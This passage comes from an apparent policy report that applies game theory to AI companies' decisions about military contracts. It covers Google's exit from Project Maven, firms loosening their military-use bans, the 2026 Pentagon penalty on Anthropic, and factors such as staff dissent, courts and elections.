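In September 2017, Google agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to bring in $250 million a year, The Intercept (2018) reported. When the news came out in March 2018, several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). It also pledged not to build AI for weapons.

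Google gave up a large potential income but suffered no known penalty, and it won one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI contracts in 2025. In this report's terms, it exercised restraint alone with h close to zero.

Project Maven continued after Google left. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, says that another company maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven, the military AI program* (2019) names Palantir as Google's replacement, while Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon. These accounts can all be true, because Maven used several contractors, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. Other large technology companies had also wanted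 Google's original contract.

Maven fits the prediction about a single willing supplier better than the 2026 dispute does, because many firms could train software to spot vehicles in drone footage, but few could match Claude. Google's exit may still have delayed the project. A member of the Maven team blamed the exit for the deaths of ten civilians in a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. He thought better AI would have prevented them. Nobody can check that claim, but refusing to supply the military can also lead to deaths.

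Firms loosened other limits without any public threat. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses in 2024. In November of that year, Meta opened Llama, its family of downloadable models, to US defence agencies and contractors, although its usage policy had ruled out military use. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security customers.

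A holdout penalty can't explain these retreats, since no firm faced one. The money available at the time was also modest. Fortune (2024) counted about $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts awarded to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, an average of about $2 million each. In November 2024, much of the military's work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests (Fortune, 2024).

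Firms probably cared more about future business. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found more than $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI firms' defence work in the last fiscal year. This total and the earlier one cover different sets of companies, so they can't measure growth precisely. But the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI in command and control alone, according to Kraus. That prospect resembles continuing business more than a one-time prize, and continuing business undermined cooperation more in the repeated game.

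The penalty appeared only in 2026. It didn't change the position of Anthropic, its target, but it may have influenced the other firms. Nolan writes that Google could defend its deal by arguing that refusal carried serious legal and business risks. But one firm had already accepted all lawful uses before Hegseth's ultimatum, and the threat to Anthropic came at the same time as the chance for other firms to take over its work. We can't tell from the February record how much the threat and the opportunity each influenced them.

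That month Google also dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands, following an internal ethics review. The Next Web says the withdrawal became public on the day Google confirmed its classified deal. No known penalty followed. The Pentagon apparently let a firm decline a particular weapons project but would not let one keep a general veto over how its AI is used, a distinction many buyers would draw.

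### Other explanations

The companies may have disagreed about the law. OpenAI says the Pentagon made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. If OpenAI believed this, it gave up little by accepting all lawful uses, and it didn't face a prisoner's dilemma over surveillance. But legal experts told Nolan that the government may buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance in practice.

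OpenAI's later actions suggest it came to see this gap too. On March 2, it announced new contract language that covers personal data bought commercially. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* reports that Noam Brown, a lead researcher at OpenAI, said the company would stay out of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now, to leave time to deal with "potential surveillance loopholes". Different beliefs about the law may therefore help explain why OpenAI signed so quickly, but they explain less about why it stayed in the deal.

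Some firms may also sincerely want to supply the military. OpenAI wrote that the armed forces "absolutely" need strong AI models, and a Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was "proud" to support national security. A firm that thinks this way doesn't want every rival to keep a military limit, so for that firm R may be no higher than P. This would explain the quiet retreats of 2024 and 2025 better than fear does. But such statements are easy to make when a contract is at stake, and Google's exit from the drone contest suggests that its enthusiasm had limits.

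Politics and personal hostility probably did more to shape the penalty. Michael called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex" during the negotiations. Metz reports in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, thought the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's "general political vibe". Defence officials gave the less personal reason that Anthropic might raise objections at a critical moment. Either reason could explain why the Pentagon accepted assurances from OpenAI that it rejected from Anthropic.

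Personal hostility seems a weaker explanation among the companies. Altman and Amodei are former colleagues and bitter rivals, which probably made a joint refusal harder. But Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February and was renting it a data centre by May. His hostility didn't prevent a deal when both sides had something to gain, so hostility might not have prevented a profitable joint refusal either.

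The most serious challenge to the game-theoretic account is that OpenAI may have kept the same limits by other means. It supplies its models only through the cloud and says it can check for violations itself. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on board, which the contract doesn't allow. According to Forecast International, Anthropic had privately rejected a cloud-only arrangement. If OpenAI is right, it never defected, and Anthropic turned down a workable compromise.

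The argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, which needs only a data centre. Even for weapons it is incomplete, because a model in the cloud could choose targets and send them over a network. The published contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those standards as they stood at signing, so later changes to law or policy wouldn't loosen the restriction.

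Enforcement is another difficulty. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by Metz, points out that a violation may not be obvious, and that OpenAI could at most cancel its service and sue for damages. A record of military requests that OpenAI's software had blocked would be good evidence that the limits are real. Without one, it is unclear whether OpenAI defected or found a way to restrain itself with less sacrifice.

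### What the models leave out

The models treat each firm as a single player, but firms are divided. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal. Employee opposition changed the company's decision in 2018, but in 2026 Google signed a day after more than 580 employees urged it not to. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise.

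Staff can discourage a firm from defecting, but how much depends on the job market. If AI lets companies manage with fewer engineers, their influence will weaken further, though the few researchers whom every lab wants to hire may keep theirs for longer.

The buyer, too, is made up of agencies that act separately. In early March, civilian agencies began replacing Claude with models from OpenAI and Google. But US Central Command had used Claude in the attack on Iran after Hegseth's ban, according to reporting that The Intercept cites. OpenAI's contract doesn't cover the National Security Agency, which would need a separate agreement. A firm can therefore keep a limit with one agency and drop it with another, and an agency that needs a model can weaken another agency's penalty.

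Courts make the penalty uncertain as well. With δ at 0.8, a prize of 4 and a holdout penalty of 3, a firm needed to be 67% sure that its rival would hold. If it also expects a 50% chance that a court will cancel the penalty in time, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and the confidence it needs falls to 56%. Restraint becomes risk dominant again only if the chance of cancellation reaches two in three. Legal relief that takes months, or that covers only part of a penalty, lowers the required confidence by less.

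Elections may replace the buyer. In the reputation example with δ at 0.9, a permanent penalty of 1 per round cut the value of keeping a limit from 20 to 10, less than the 12 from dropping it. If a firm expects the penalty to end after 15 rounds, keeping the limit is worth slightly more than 12, so the firm keeps it. With four rounds a year, 15 rounds is a little less than one presidential term.

An election can also take away the rewards for signing. A later administration might cancel a defector's contracts, or Congress might legislate limits for every supplier. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from doing so, although advocates hoped to add military AI safeguards to the annual defence bill. One group wanted a "five-second rule", which would guarantee a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. If such a rule became law, a firm that had refused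 to sell without the safeguard would no longer be at a competitive disadvantage.
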